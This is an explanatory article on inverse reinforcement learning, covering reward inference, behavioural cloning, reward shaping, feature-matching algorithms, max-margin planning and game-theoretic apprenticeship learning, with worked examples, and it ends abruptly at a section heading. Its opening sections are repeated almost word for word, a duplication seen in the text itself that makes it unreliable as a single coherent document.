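# Feature-matching and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from linear rewards to neural networks

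## Inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward function an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Engineers care about the inverse problem because people can often perform a task well but can't write a formula that scores it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early case in which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the learned reward to teach advanced manoeuvres to a real remote-controlled helicopter.

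Lecture slides from McGill (2024) credit Kalman with first posing the problem in control theory, as "inverse optimal control", in 1964, and Ng and Russell with the first version for Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in 2000. Abbeel and Ng (2004) started one family of methods in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by looking for a policy whose behaviour has the same averages as the expert's. Ziebart and colleagues added a probabilistic model of the expert's choices in 2008, and Ho and Ermon moved from averages to the whole distribution of visited states and actions in 2016. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tried to recover a reward that stays useful when the environment changes.

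### The forward problem

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and arrives in a next state s′. The dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state, and they depend only on the current state and action, never on the earlier history. The agent also receives a reward r, which can depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the whole transition from s through a to s′. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The return of a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, is the discounted sum of its rewards:

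r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may name a single action for each state or give a probability π(a | s) to every action. The value V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and follows π afterwards. The advantage, A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state. An agent that knows the optimal Q-function can act optimally by taking an action with the highest Q-value in each state.

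### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of finding the reward function of a Markov decision process from observed optimal behaviour. They had in mind machines that learn a skill from someone who already has it, and scientists who want to know what reward a natural system is optimising. The observed agent is usually called the expert, and the agent that learns from it the learner. Ng and Russell first treated the case where the learner knows the expert's entire policy, then the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of trajectories.

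It is worth seeing what a reward must satisfy. Suppose there are finitely many states, the reward depends on the state alone, and R is the list of rewards, one per state. Relabel the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The reward of the current state is the same whatever the agent does next, so, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows, the expert is optimal exactly when action 1 leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to: P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. The expert's values obey V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V and substituting gives

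(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix.

These are linear inequalities in R. Doubling a solution or adding two solutions gives another solution. R = 0 satisfies them for every policy, since an agent that never receives any reward cannot do better by acting differently. Ng and Russell called this multiplicity of solutions degeneracy and treated it as the central difficulty of the subject. They preferred a reward that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, which turns the search into a linear program. They offered this rule as a natural heuristic, but other rules are equally consistent with the data.

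### Why not copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning learns a policy from demonstrations without using a reward. It treats the expert's states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and fits the policy by supervised learning. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for physical systems, gives the loss for policies that output probabilities as −log π(a | s) averaged over the demonstrations. The method needs no interaction with the environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the method's earliest successes. This 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University drove a vehicle from camera images using a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units.

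Supervised learning assumes that test cases resemble training cases, but a policy's own actions determine which states come next. If a driving policy cloned from an expert drifts towards the verge, it soon reaches a position the expert was never in, and the demonstrations contain no example of how to recover.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that a cloned policy can fall short of the expert by as much as T²ε, where T is the number of steps in the task, each worth between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the policy errs in the states that the expert visits. At each step, the policy has a chance of roughly ε of making its first mistake, which can spoil all the remaining steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the worst case is a loss of 10 out of a possible 100, compared with 0.1 if each mistake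 affected only its own step. The bound is tight in the sense that the loss does grow with the square of T in some problems.

Their own remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), involves no reward. The learner runs its current policy, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. The loss is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The gain is large when the expert can recover quickly, because u is then a small constant, but it disappears when a mistake cannot be undone and u grows with T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, querying the expert gives no improvement over cloning.

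Later work, reviewed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), found that the problem differs between discrete and continuous settings. With discrete states and actions, Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the loss function may be enough to remove the harmful dependence on task length. In continuous control, where a robot sets torques and positions, Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that errors can compound exponentially and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents it. Practitioners often have the policy choose several actions at a time and carry them out, a technique called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that predicting the expert's actions from past states reduces the compounding, and finds that a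 policy that acts on delayed information gets the same reduction. In experiments where the learner sees less than the expert does, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) finds strong dependence on task length, and suggests that a policy class unable to represent the right behaviour may matter more as a cause than a shortage of data.

Compounding error is a reason to look beyond behavioural cloning, especially in continuous control, but it is a weaker argument for learning a reward than it appeared in 2010. In principle, a learned reward helps because it scores actions in states the expert never visited, and a learner that practises against it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes during training. This requires access to the environment or a good simulator, and practice on a real robot can be expensive or unsafe.

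The better argument, to my mind an argument that no repair to cloning can answer, is reuse.

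## Inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function an agent is pursuing from a record of its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Engineers care about the inverse problem because people can often perform a task well without being able to write down a formula that scores it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early case in which researchers learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the learned reward to teach advanced manoeuvres to a real remote-controlled helicopter.

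The problem first arose in control theory. Lecture slides from McGill (2024) credit Kalman with posing "inverse optimal control" in 1964, and Ng and Russell with the first version for Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in 2000. One family of later methods looks for a policy whose behaviour has the same averages as the expert's. Abbeel and Ng began it with *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), and Ziebart and colleagues added a probabilistic model of the expert's choices in 2008. Ho and Ermon moved from averages to the whole distribution of visited states and actions in 2016. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Fu, Luo and Levine tried to recover a reward that stays useful when the environment changes.

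### The forward problem

A Markov decision process describes an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent is in some state s, takes an action a and arrives in a next state s′. The dynamics, T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state, and they depend only on the current state and action, never on the earlier history. The agent also receives a reward r, which can depend on the state alone, on the state and the action, or on the whole transition from s through a to s′. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The return of a trajectory, meaning a sequence of states and actions, is the discounted sum of its rewards:

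r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10.

A policy π is the agent's rule for acting. It either picks one action in each state or assigns each action a probability π(a | s). The value V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s, whether or not π would choose it, and then follows π. The advantage A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice in that state. An optimal policy has the highest attainable value in every state. An agent that knows the optimal Q-function can act optimally without further planning by taking an action with the highest Q-value in each state.

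### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked how to extract the reward function of a Markov decision process from observed, optimal behaviour. They suggested that this could help a machine learn a skill from someone who already has it, or help a scientist find out what reward a natural system is optimising. The observed agent is usually called the expert, and the agent that learns from it is called the learner. Ng and Russell first treated the case where the learner knows the expert's entire policy, and then the more realistic case where it has only a finite set of trajectories.

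The condition that a reward must satisfy is short enough to derive. Suppose there are finitely many states, the reward depends on the state alone, and R is the list of rewards, one per state. Relabel the actions so that the expert always takes action 1. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, and Pₐ the matrix under some other action a. The reward of the current state is the same whatever the agent does next. So, as Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows, the expert is optimal exactly when action 1 leads on average to next states at least as valuable as those that any other action leads to: P₁V ≥ PₐV in every state. The expert's values obey V = R + γP₁V. Solving for V and substituting gives

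(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a,

where I is the identity matrix.

These inequalities are linear in R, and doubling any solution or adding two together gives another solution. R = 0 satisfies them for every policy, since an agent that gets no reward for anything cannot do better by acting differently. Ng and Russell called this abundance of solutions degeneracy and treated it as the key issue in every version of the problem. They preferred a reward that separates the expert's policy as sharply as possible from worse ones, which turns the search into a linear program. They offered this rule as a natural heuristic, and the data give no reason to prefer it to other rules.

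### Why not copy the actions?

A learner can get a policy from demonstrations without a reward. Behavioural cloning does this by supervised learning, with the expert's states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for physical systems, gives the loss for probabilistic policies as −log π(a | s) averaged over the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning needs no interaction with the environment. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the method's earliest successes. ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University, used a neural network with a single hidden layer of five units to drive a vehicle from camera images.

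A policy's own actions determine which states come next, which can break supervised learning's assumption that test cases resemble training cases. A cloned driver that drifts towards the verge soon reaches a position the expert was never in, and the demonstrations contain no example of how to recover.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how far a cloned policy can fall short of the expert. If the task lasts T steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and the policy errs with probability ε in the states that the expert visits, the shortfall can be as much as T²ε. This is because the policy has a chance of roughly ε of making its first mistake at each step, and that mistake can spoil all the remaining steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound allows a loss of 10 out of a possible 100, whereas the loss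 would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only its own step. The bound is tight, in the sense that problems exist in which the loss grows with the square of T.

DAgger (dataset aggregation) reduces the compounding errors of cloning without using a reward. The learner runs its current policy, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The loss is then roughly uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The gain over cloning is large when the expert can recover quickly, because u is then a small constant, but it disappears when one mistake is fatal, because u then grows with T. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, in the worst case, being able to query the expert gives no improvement over cloning.

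Later work, reviewed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), shows that the effect of task length on behaviour cloning depends on the setting. With discrete states and actions, Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that changing the loss function may be enough to remove the harmful dependence on task length. In continuous control, where a robot sets torques and positions, Simchowitz and colleagues showed in 2025 that errors can compound exponentially and that no change to the learning procedure alone prevents this. Practitioners often have the policy commit to several actions at a time (action chunking). *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that predicting the expert's actions from past states reduces the compounding, and finds that a policy acting on delayed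 information gets the same reduction. In experiments on partially observable tasks, *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) finds that the performance of cloning depends strongly on task length, and suggests that a policy class unable to represent the right behaviour may be a more important cause than a shortage of data.

Compounding error is a reason to consider alternatives to behavioural cloning, especially in continuous control, but it is a weaker argument for learning a reward than it appeared in 2010. In principle, a learned reward helps because it scores actions in states the expert never visited, and a learner that trains with it experiences the consequences of its own mistakes. This training requires access to the environment or a good simulator, and practice on a real robot can be expensive or unsafe.

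Reuse is the better argument for inferring a reward, because no repair to cloning addresses it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, imagine a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, but has no guidance at a junction the expert never passed. A learner that infers the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, make the same point about changes in the dynamics, since slightly noisier or less noisy transitions can make a policy useless while the reward still applies. Sometimes people want to know the reward itself, as Ramachandran and Amir note of preference elicitation, which doesn't require training a policy.

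### Two ambiguities

All of this assumes the learner has found the right reward. Fu and colleagues name two obstacles to finding it. Many optimal policies can fit the same set of demonstrations, and each of those policies can be optimal under many rewards.

The all-zero reward is the crudest instance of the first. A subtler one comes from reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner towards its goal. Careless shaping changes which behaviour is optimal. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle with four positions on the way to a goal with a reward of 100, where each step has a reward of −1. If a designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward step, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. The bicycle can then go forward and back forever, gaining 1 on each round trip without reaching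 the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm reported similar behaviour in 1998 from a simulated bicycle that they rewarded for driving towards the goal and did not punish for driving away. It rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, found the safe way to do it. Choose any function Φ of the state, the potential, and add

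γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of each transition from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping. On the bicycle's road, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and no discounting, a forward step still gains 3 but a backward step now loses 3, so the round trip earns exactly what it did before the designer interfered. The general reason is that the added terms cancel along a trajectory. Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, the next step takes that potential away again, and with γ below 1 and a bounded Φ only −Φ(s₀) survives, whatever the agent does. Every optimal Q-value therefore moves from Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The shift is the same for all actions in a state, so their ranking, and with it the optimal policy, stays put.

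A designer can use potential-based shaping to help an agent learn without changing the optimal policy. This freedom is a problem for inverse reinforcement learning, because observing an optimal agent cannot reveal which potential function Φ, if any, its reward contains. Fu and colleagues trace failures of transfer to this ambiguity. The 1999 paper also shows that potential-based shaping and positive linear rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the decision process. In any particular process, more rewards may share the same optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises the full set and cites work that used behaviour from several tasks to narrow it.

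The second ambiguity concerns behaviour, because quite different policies can match the same summary of the expert's demonstrations. A learner has only finitely many demonstrations and usually compares itself with the expert through such a summary, such as feature expectations, the expected discounted totals of a fixed list of measured quantities.

A commuter's choice of route illustrates both problems. Three routes lead from home to work, with 0, 1 and 2 tolls, and over many mornings the commuter takes them with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an average of 0.5 tolls per trip. Each trip consists of one decision from one state, so dynamics and discounting play no part. A second commuter who takes the free route on three mornings in four and the two-toll route on the rest also averages 0.5 tolls. A learner given only the average cannot tell the two commuters apart. Even with the full frequencies,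 the first ambiguity remains. Someone who strictly maximises reward would mix three routes only if all three were equally good, so on Ng and Russell's assumption of optimal behaviour the commuter does not mind tolls. That is hard to believe of someone who avoids them on six mornings in ten, and it is one reason why later methods let the expert sometimes choose worse actions.

### Three goals

How much either ambiguity matters depends on the learner's purpose. To imitate the expert, the learner needs a policy that does about as well as the expert's under the expert's own reward. Abbeel and Ng prove that their algorithm finds such a policy, even though it may never recover that reward. Arora and Doshi recommend measuring success by the difference in value between the learner's policy and the expert's under the true reward. Researchers can compute this difference only in experiments where they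 chose the reward themselves.

A different aim is to explain the demonstrations by finding a reward, and a model of how the expert chooses, that together make the recorded behaviour likely. This is enough to predict further behaviour of the same kind, such as which road the commuter will take tomorrow.

The most demanding aim is to infer a reward that transfers, meaning it can be used to train a new policy after the environment changes. If the city puts a toll on the free route, a policy of taking that route six mornings in ten is out of date. A reward that subtracts a fixed amount per toll still applies, and the learner can use it to work out the new choice. But a reward that assigns one number to each named route could have explained the old frequencies just as well, and a policy trained on it would take the newly tolled route as often as before.

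## Matching feature expectations

An agent can imitate an expert without knowing the expert's reward, and Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method relies on this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer can list, but that the weights are unknown. In driving, their main example, the features might be collisions, lanes and following distance.

### Why a match is enough

Let φ(s) be a list of k features of the state s, each between 0 and 1, and let the expert's reward be R(s) = w·φ(s), where w is the unknown list of weights. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. The feature expectations of a policy π are the expected discounted sums of the features along its trajectories:

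μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

If one feature equals 1 whenever the car is in the right lane and 0 otherwise, the corresponding entry of μ(π) is the discounted time that the car spends in the right lane under π. Since the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of π is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return for any weights.

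A near match is almost as good. Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations, and suppose the learner finds a policy π with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε. Then

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the Euclidean length of w is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which is at most 1. So the learner's return is within ε of the expert's.

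The argument holds for all admissible weights, so the learner does not need to know the expert's weights. For the same reason, a successful match does not reveal which weights are the expert's. The argument also holds when the expert performs poorly, so a learner that matches a bad driver's feature expectations will drive about as badly.

### Two algorithms

A learner cannot simply set its feature expectations to the values it wants. It can choose a reward, solve the resulting reinforcement learning problem, and see what feature expectations the solution has. Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm repeats this:

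1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations, μ₀.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t, which is max over w of min over j of w·(μ_E − μⱼ).
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

Step 2 is a quadratic program, the same one a support vector machine solves to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Here, one group is the expert's feature expectations and the other is those of the learner's policies. Christiano's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore treats the learned reward as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner, and step 4 as the search for a policy that the classifier labels as the expert's.

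When the algorithm stops, no reward weights make the expert better than every policy in the collection by more than ε. At least one policy therefore comes within ε of the expert under the true weights, but those weights are unknown, so the algorithm cannot identify which one. Abbeel and Ng suggest two ways to proceed. The designer can inspect the policies and choose one, and a geometrical argument limits the number worth inspecting to k + 1. Alternatively, the learner can mix the policies. It finds the weighted average of the μⱼ that is closest to μ_E and uses the weights of that average as probabilities. At the start of each trajectory, it draws one policy at random with these probabilities and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations equal the weighted average, so the inequality above applies to it.

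Mixing policies is often unavoidable, because every reward has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, while the expert's feature expectations may lie between those of several such policies. The guarantee then applies to the average over many trajectories, and any single trajectory may come from a policy that does much worse than the expert.

The projection algorithm replaces the quadratic program with a line of arithmetic. It keeps a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and uses the gap w = μ_E − μ̄ as the next set of weights. Once it has an optimal policy for those weights, with feature expectations μ_new, it moves μ̄ along the straight line towards μ_new and stops at the point nearest the expert:

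μ̄ ← μ̄ + λ(μ_new − μ̄), where λ = (μ_new − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ_new − μ̄‖²

The number λ lies between 0 and 1. The new mixture follows the new policy with probability λ and the old mixture otherwise. The algorithm ends when the gap is at most ε.

### The commuter's routes

The commuter from the previous section takes routes 1, 2 and 3 with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each route has its own indicator feature, so μ_E = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), and the projection algorithm starts from a policy that always takes route 3. Solving the reinforcement learning problem here means picking the route with the largest weight.

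| Current mixture of routes 1, 2, 3 | Distance to the commuter | Weights on routes 1, 2, 3 | Best route under these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.12 | 0.60, 0.30, −0.90 | 1 |
| 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 0.37 | −0.15, 0.30, −0.15 | 2 |
| 0.54, 0.28, 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.06, 0.02, −0.08 | 1 |

The algorithm adds route 1 to get from the first row to the second. The difference between route 1 and route 3 is (1, 0, −1). Its dot product with the gap is 1.5 and its squared length is 2, so λ = 1.5/2 = 0.75. The learner now takes route 1 on three mornings in four.

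The behaviour is clearly converging, but the weights are not. One more iteration reduces the distance to 0.08 and makes route 2 the best route again. In the second row, the commuter's favourite route has a negative weight only because the current mixture uses it too often. The weights measure how the mixture's use of each route still differs from the commuter's, which has little to do with how much the commuter likes each route. Planning with the reward from the second row would mean taking route 2 every morning.

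The max-margin algorithm takes the same first two steps and then stops. Once it has found all three routes, mixing them in proportions 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 matches the commuter's feature expectations exactly. The margin is then zero, so no reward weights score the commuter above the learner, and the algorithm has no basis for searching further for a reward.

### How much computation and data?

Abbeel and Ng prove that both algorithms stop after a number of iterations of order at most

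k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

The proof is geometric. The new policy is optimal for weights that point from the current mixture towards the expert, so its feature expectations lie at least as far in that direction as the expert's. The line from the mixture to the new policy therefore passes closer to the expert than the mixture was. Each iteration multiplies the distance to the expert by at most √(k/(k + (1 − γ)²ε²)).

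This worst case is very slow. Dividing the error ε by the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ), gives a normalised error of (1 − γ)ε. With 64 features and a normalised error of 0.1, the guaranteed progress is less than 0.01% per iteration, and the explicit bound in the proof is about 56,000 iterations. In the commuter example, by contrast, the mixture closed two thirds of the gap in its first step.

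The other theorem concerns demonstrations. The learner has to estimate μ_E by averaging over m recorded trajectories. To come within ε of the expert's return with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ).

For 64 features, a normalised error of 0.1 and a failure probability δ of 0.05, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories, more than most experts would be willing to demonstrate.

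In practice the learner needed far fewer demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where an agent can move in four directions but each move has a 30% chance of being replaced by a random one. They divided the grid into 64 square regions with one indicator feature each, and gave each region a 10% chance of having a positive reward. The expert followed the optimal policy. They varied the number of demonstrations from one to 100,000, and the learner needed only a few to approach the expert's performance. When they specified which regions had rewards, but not how large the rewards were, it needed even fewer.

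The experiment compared feature matching with three simple ways of copying the expert. One repeated the expert's action in any state it had seen and acted at random elsewhere, and it needed many more demonstrations. The other two used a single rule for each region, based on how often the expert took each action there, and never reached the expert's level because these rules were too coarse. The comparison somewhat favored feature matching because the learner planned with an exact model of the grid's transition probabilities. It used the demonstrations only to find out where the expert wanted to go, while the copying methods also had to learn how to get there.

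### Five ways to drive

The driving experiment has no true reward. One of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately bad. The car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other cars, and can steer into any of three lanes or off the road on either side. Fifteen features record the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 iterations, the researchers looked through the policies and picked one for each style.

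| Style | Collisions: driver / learned | Most-used lane: driver / learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.000 / 0.000 | right: 0.598 / 0.604 | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | right: 0.470 / 0.576 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | right: 0.706 / 0.745 | −0.106 |
| Off-road, returning to the right lane to hit cars | 0.060 / 0.057 | off-road right: 0.706 / 0.733 | 0.108 |
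| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | middle: 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.009 |

The entries for collisions and lanes are shares of driving time. The match is good but not exact. For example, the nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent only 32% there. Some mismatch is expected when the researchers choose a single policy instead of the mixture.

The weights look sensible too. Collisions have a negative weight for the two careful styles, a positive one for the two aggressive styles, and a weight close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars. However, Abbeel and Ng do not claim that the method recovered what each driver wanted, and their theory gives no guarantee about any particular set of weights. Each row shows the weights behind one policy that a person picked out of about thirty, and the commuter's example shows how much the weights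 can change from one iteration to the next.

### One reward for many maps

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted a stable reward that a robot could use on new terrain. They had in mind outdoor robots that compute the lowest-cost path across a map. Designers of these robots spent much time hand-tuning the costs assigned to grass, slopes and trees. The training data consist of several maps, each with a path drawn by a person, and the maps may have different starting points and goals.

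Their method looks for weights under which each demonstrated path beats every other path on its map, and beats the very different ones by more. Let L(π) be the loss of a plan π, for instance the number of cells it visits that the demonstrated path does not. In its simplest form, and written in rewards, the method minimises

(c/2)‖w‖² + average over maps of [max over π of (w·μ(π) + L(π)) − w·μ_E],

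where c is a small positive constant. The bracket is zero only if the demonstrated path wins by at least the loss of each competitor. An all-zero reward no longer passes, because with w = 0 the bracket equals the loss of the worst path.

The training loop needs only a fast path planner. On each map, the algorithm adds the loss to the reward, which gives paths a bonus for straying from the demonstration, and uses the planner to find the best path. It then shifts the weights towards the features of the demonstrated path and away from those of the planned one. If the planner returns the demonstrated path despite the bonus, the weights are already good on that map.

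The penalty on ‖w‖² gives this objective exactly one minimum, and the weights converge to it with steadily shrinking steps. The resulting reward is unique because of the designer's choice of loss and penalty, and other choices would give a different reward from the same paths.

Ratliff and colleagues first tested their planner on a satellite image, with a single example path for each of two behaviours. It learned from one path to follow the road on a part of the map it had not seen, and from the other to keep to the trees. In a second test, with laser measurements taken from a helicopter, they also trained a classifier to predict the next move directly. The classifier chose correctly 70 to 85% of the time but produced poor paths, much like the cloned policies of the previous section. Costs that a person assigned by labelling regions of the map worked better than the classifier but clearly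 worse than the learned reward.

Ratliff and colleagues consider feature matching a strong requirement, since a learner that matches the expert does as well as the expert under every linear reward. They only require the demonstrated behaviour to score highest under the learned reward. However, unless routes tie, the optimal plan for that reward would send the commuter down the same route every morning, so it could not reproduce the route proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

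### Doing better than the expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that Abbeel and Ng's bound is two-sided, so a learner that matches the expert's feature expectations can do neither much better nor much worse than the expert, even if the expert is poor. They remove the upper limit by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature, for example that speed is good and collisions are bad, and defines the features so that more is always better. The weights are then non-negative and add up to 1.

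They treat learning as a game. The learner picks a mixture of policies ψ, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst in comparison with the expert. The value of the game is

v* = max over ψ of min over w of w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E).

The best margin over the expert that the learner can guarantee is never negative, because the learner could always match the expert. It is positive if some mixture of policies beats the expert on every feature. Suppose the only feature is the absence of tolls, and the expert is a commuter who pays 0.5 tolls per trip on average. If the learner is told that tolls are bad, it will take the free route every day. It then no longer imitates the commuter, but this is the right choice if tolls are all that matters.

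The algorithm begins with equal weights. In each round, it finds an optimal policy for the current weights and compares that policy with the expert feature by feature. It shrinks the weights of the features on which the policy did well, so the features on which it fell behind count for more in the next round. After T rounds, the learner mixes all T policies with equal probability. The mixture's return is at least the expert's plus v*, minus an error ε.

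The number of rounds grows with log k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k log k. The bound on demonstrations also loses its factor of k, because when the weights add up to 1, the error in the return cannot exceed the largest error in any one feature, so the learner need not control the Euclidean distance over all of them. In the 64-feature case, the new formula gives about 14,000 trajectories if the optimal policies and their feature expectations are exact. After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire believe the same improvement applies to the projection algorithm.

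They compared the two algorithms in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove fast and did not care about collisions, averaging 1.1 per second. The projection algorithm matched both the speed and the collision rate, while the new algorithm matched the speed but had only 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, tried to hit cars (2.23 collisions per second) and kept leaving the road. The projection algorithm copied all of this behavior, while the new algorithm drove at medium speed and had no collisions.

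The algorithm drove exactly the same way without an expert to learn from, so most of this success comes from the signs of the features rather than the demonstrations. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can include both the feature and its negative. If they do this for every feature, v* becomes zero and the algorithm goes back to imitating the expert.

### A single linear program

All the algorithms so far solve a complete planning problem in every iteration, and most of them end with a mixture. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, get rid of both. Their variables are the entries of the occupancy measure x(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits state s and takes action a there. An occupancy measure has to balance. The visits to a state must equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted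 arrivals from elsewhere:

Σₐ x(s, a) = α(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a} x(s′, a) T(s | s′, a),

where α(s) is the probability of starting in s. Any non-negative x that satisfies these equations belongs to a real policy, and dividing gives that policy: π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σₐ x(s, a).

Feature expectations are linear in the occupancy measure x, so the game can be written as a single linear program. Its solution is the x that maximizes the learner's smallest advantage over the expert on any feature, subject to the balance equations.

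The same division turns any mixture into a single policy with the same expected return. The learner averages the component policies' occupancy measures and then divides, which gives more weight in each state to the policies that visit it often. This works for Abbeel and Ng's mixtures if the occupancy measures can be computed. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the feature expectations are the occupancy measure, so feature matching is a restricted form of the occupancy matching that Ho and Ermon later proposed.

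On a 48 by 48 grid with 2,304 regions, the linear program took 11 seconds to find a policy with at least 95% of the expert's return. The fastest version of the 2007 algorithm that Syed and colleagues tried took 1,128 seconds. On a 256 by 256 grid with 64 regions, the times were 589 and 1,470 seconds.

The linear program is faster than the 2007 algorithm but can produce worse policies when the expert is poor. For one driving test, Syed and colleagues designed an expert that was the best possible at going fast and mediocre at everything else, then scored the learned policies under 10,000 randomly drawn sets of weights. The expert averaged 8.25, the linear program 8.84 and the 2007 algorithm 9.83. The order was the same with two other one-sided experts. Both algorithms have the same theoretical guarantee, so it does not explain the difference. Syed and colleagues suggest that when several policies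 beat the expert, the linear program chooses poorly among them.

### When features are missing

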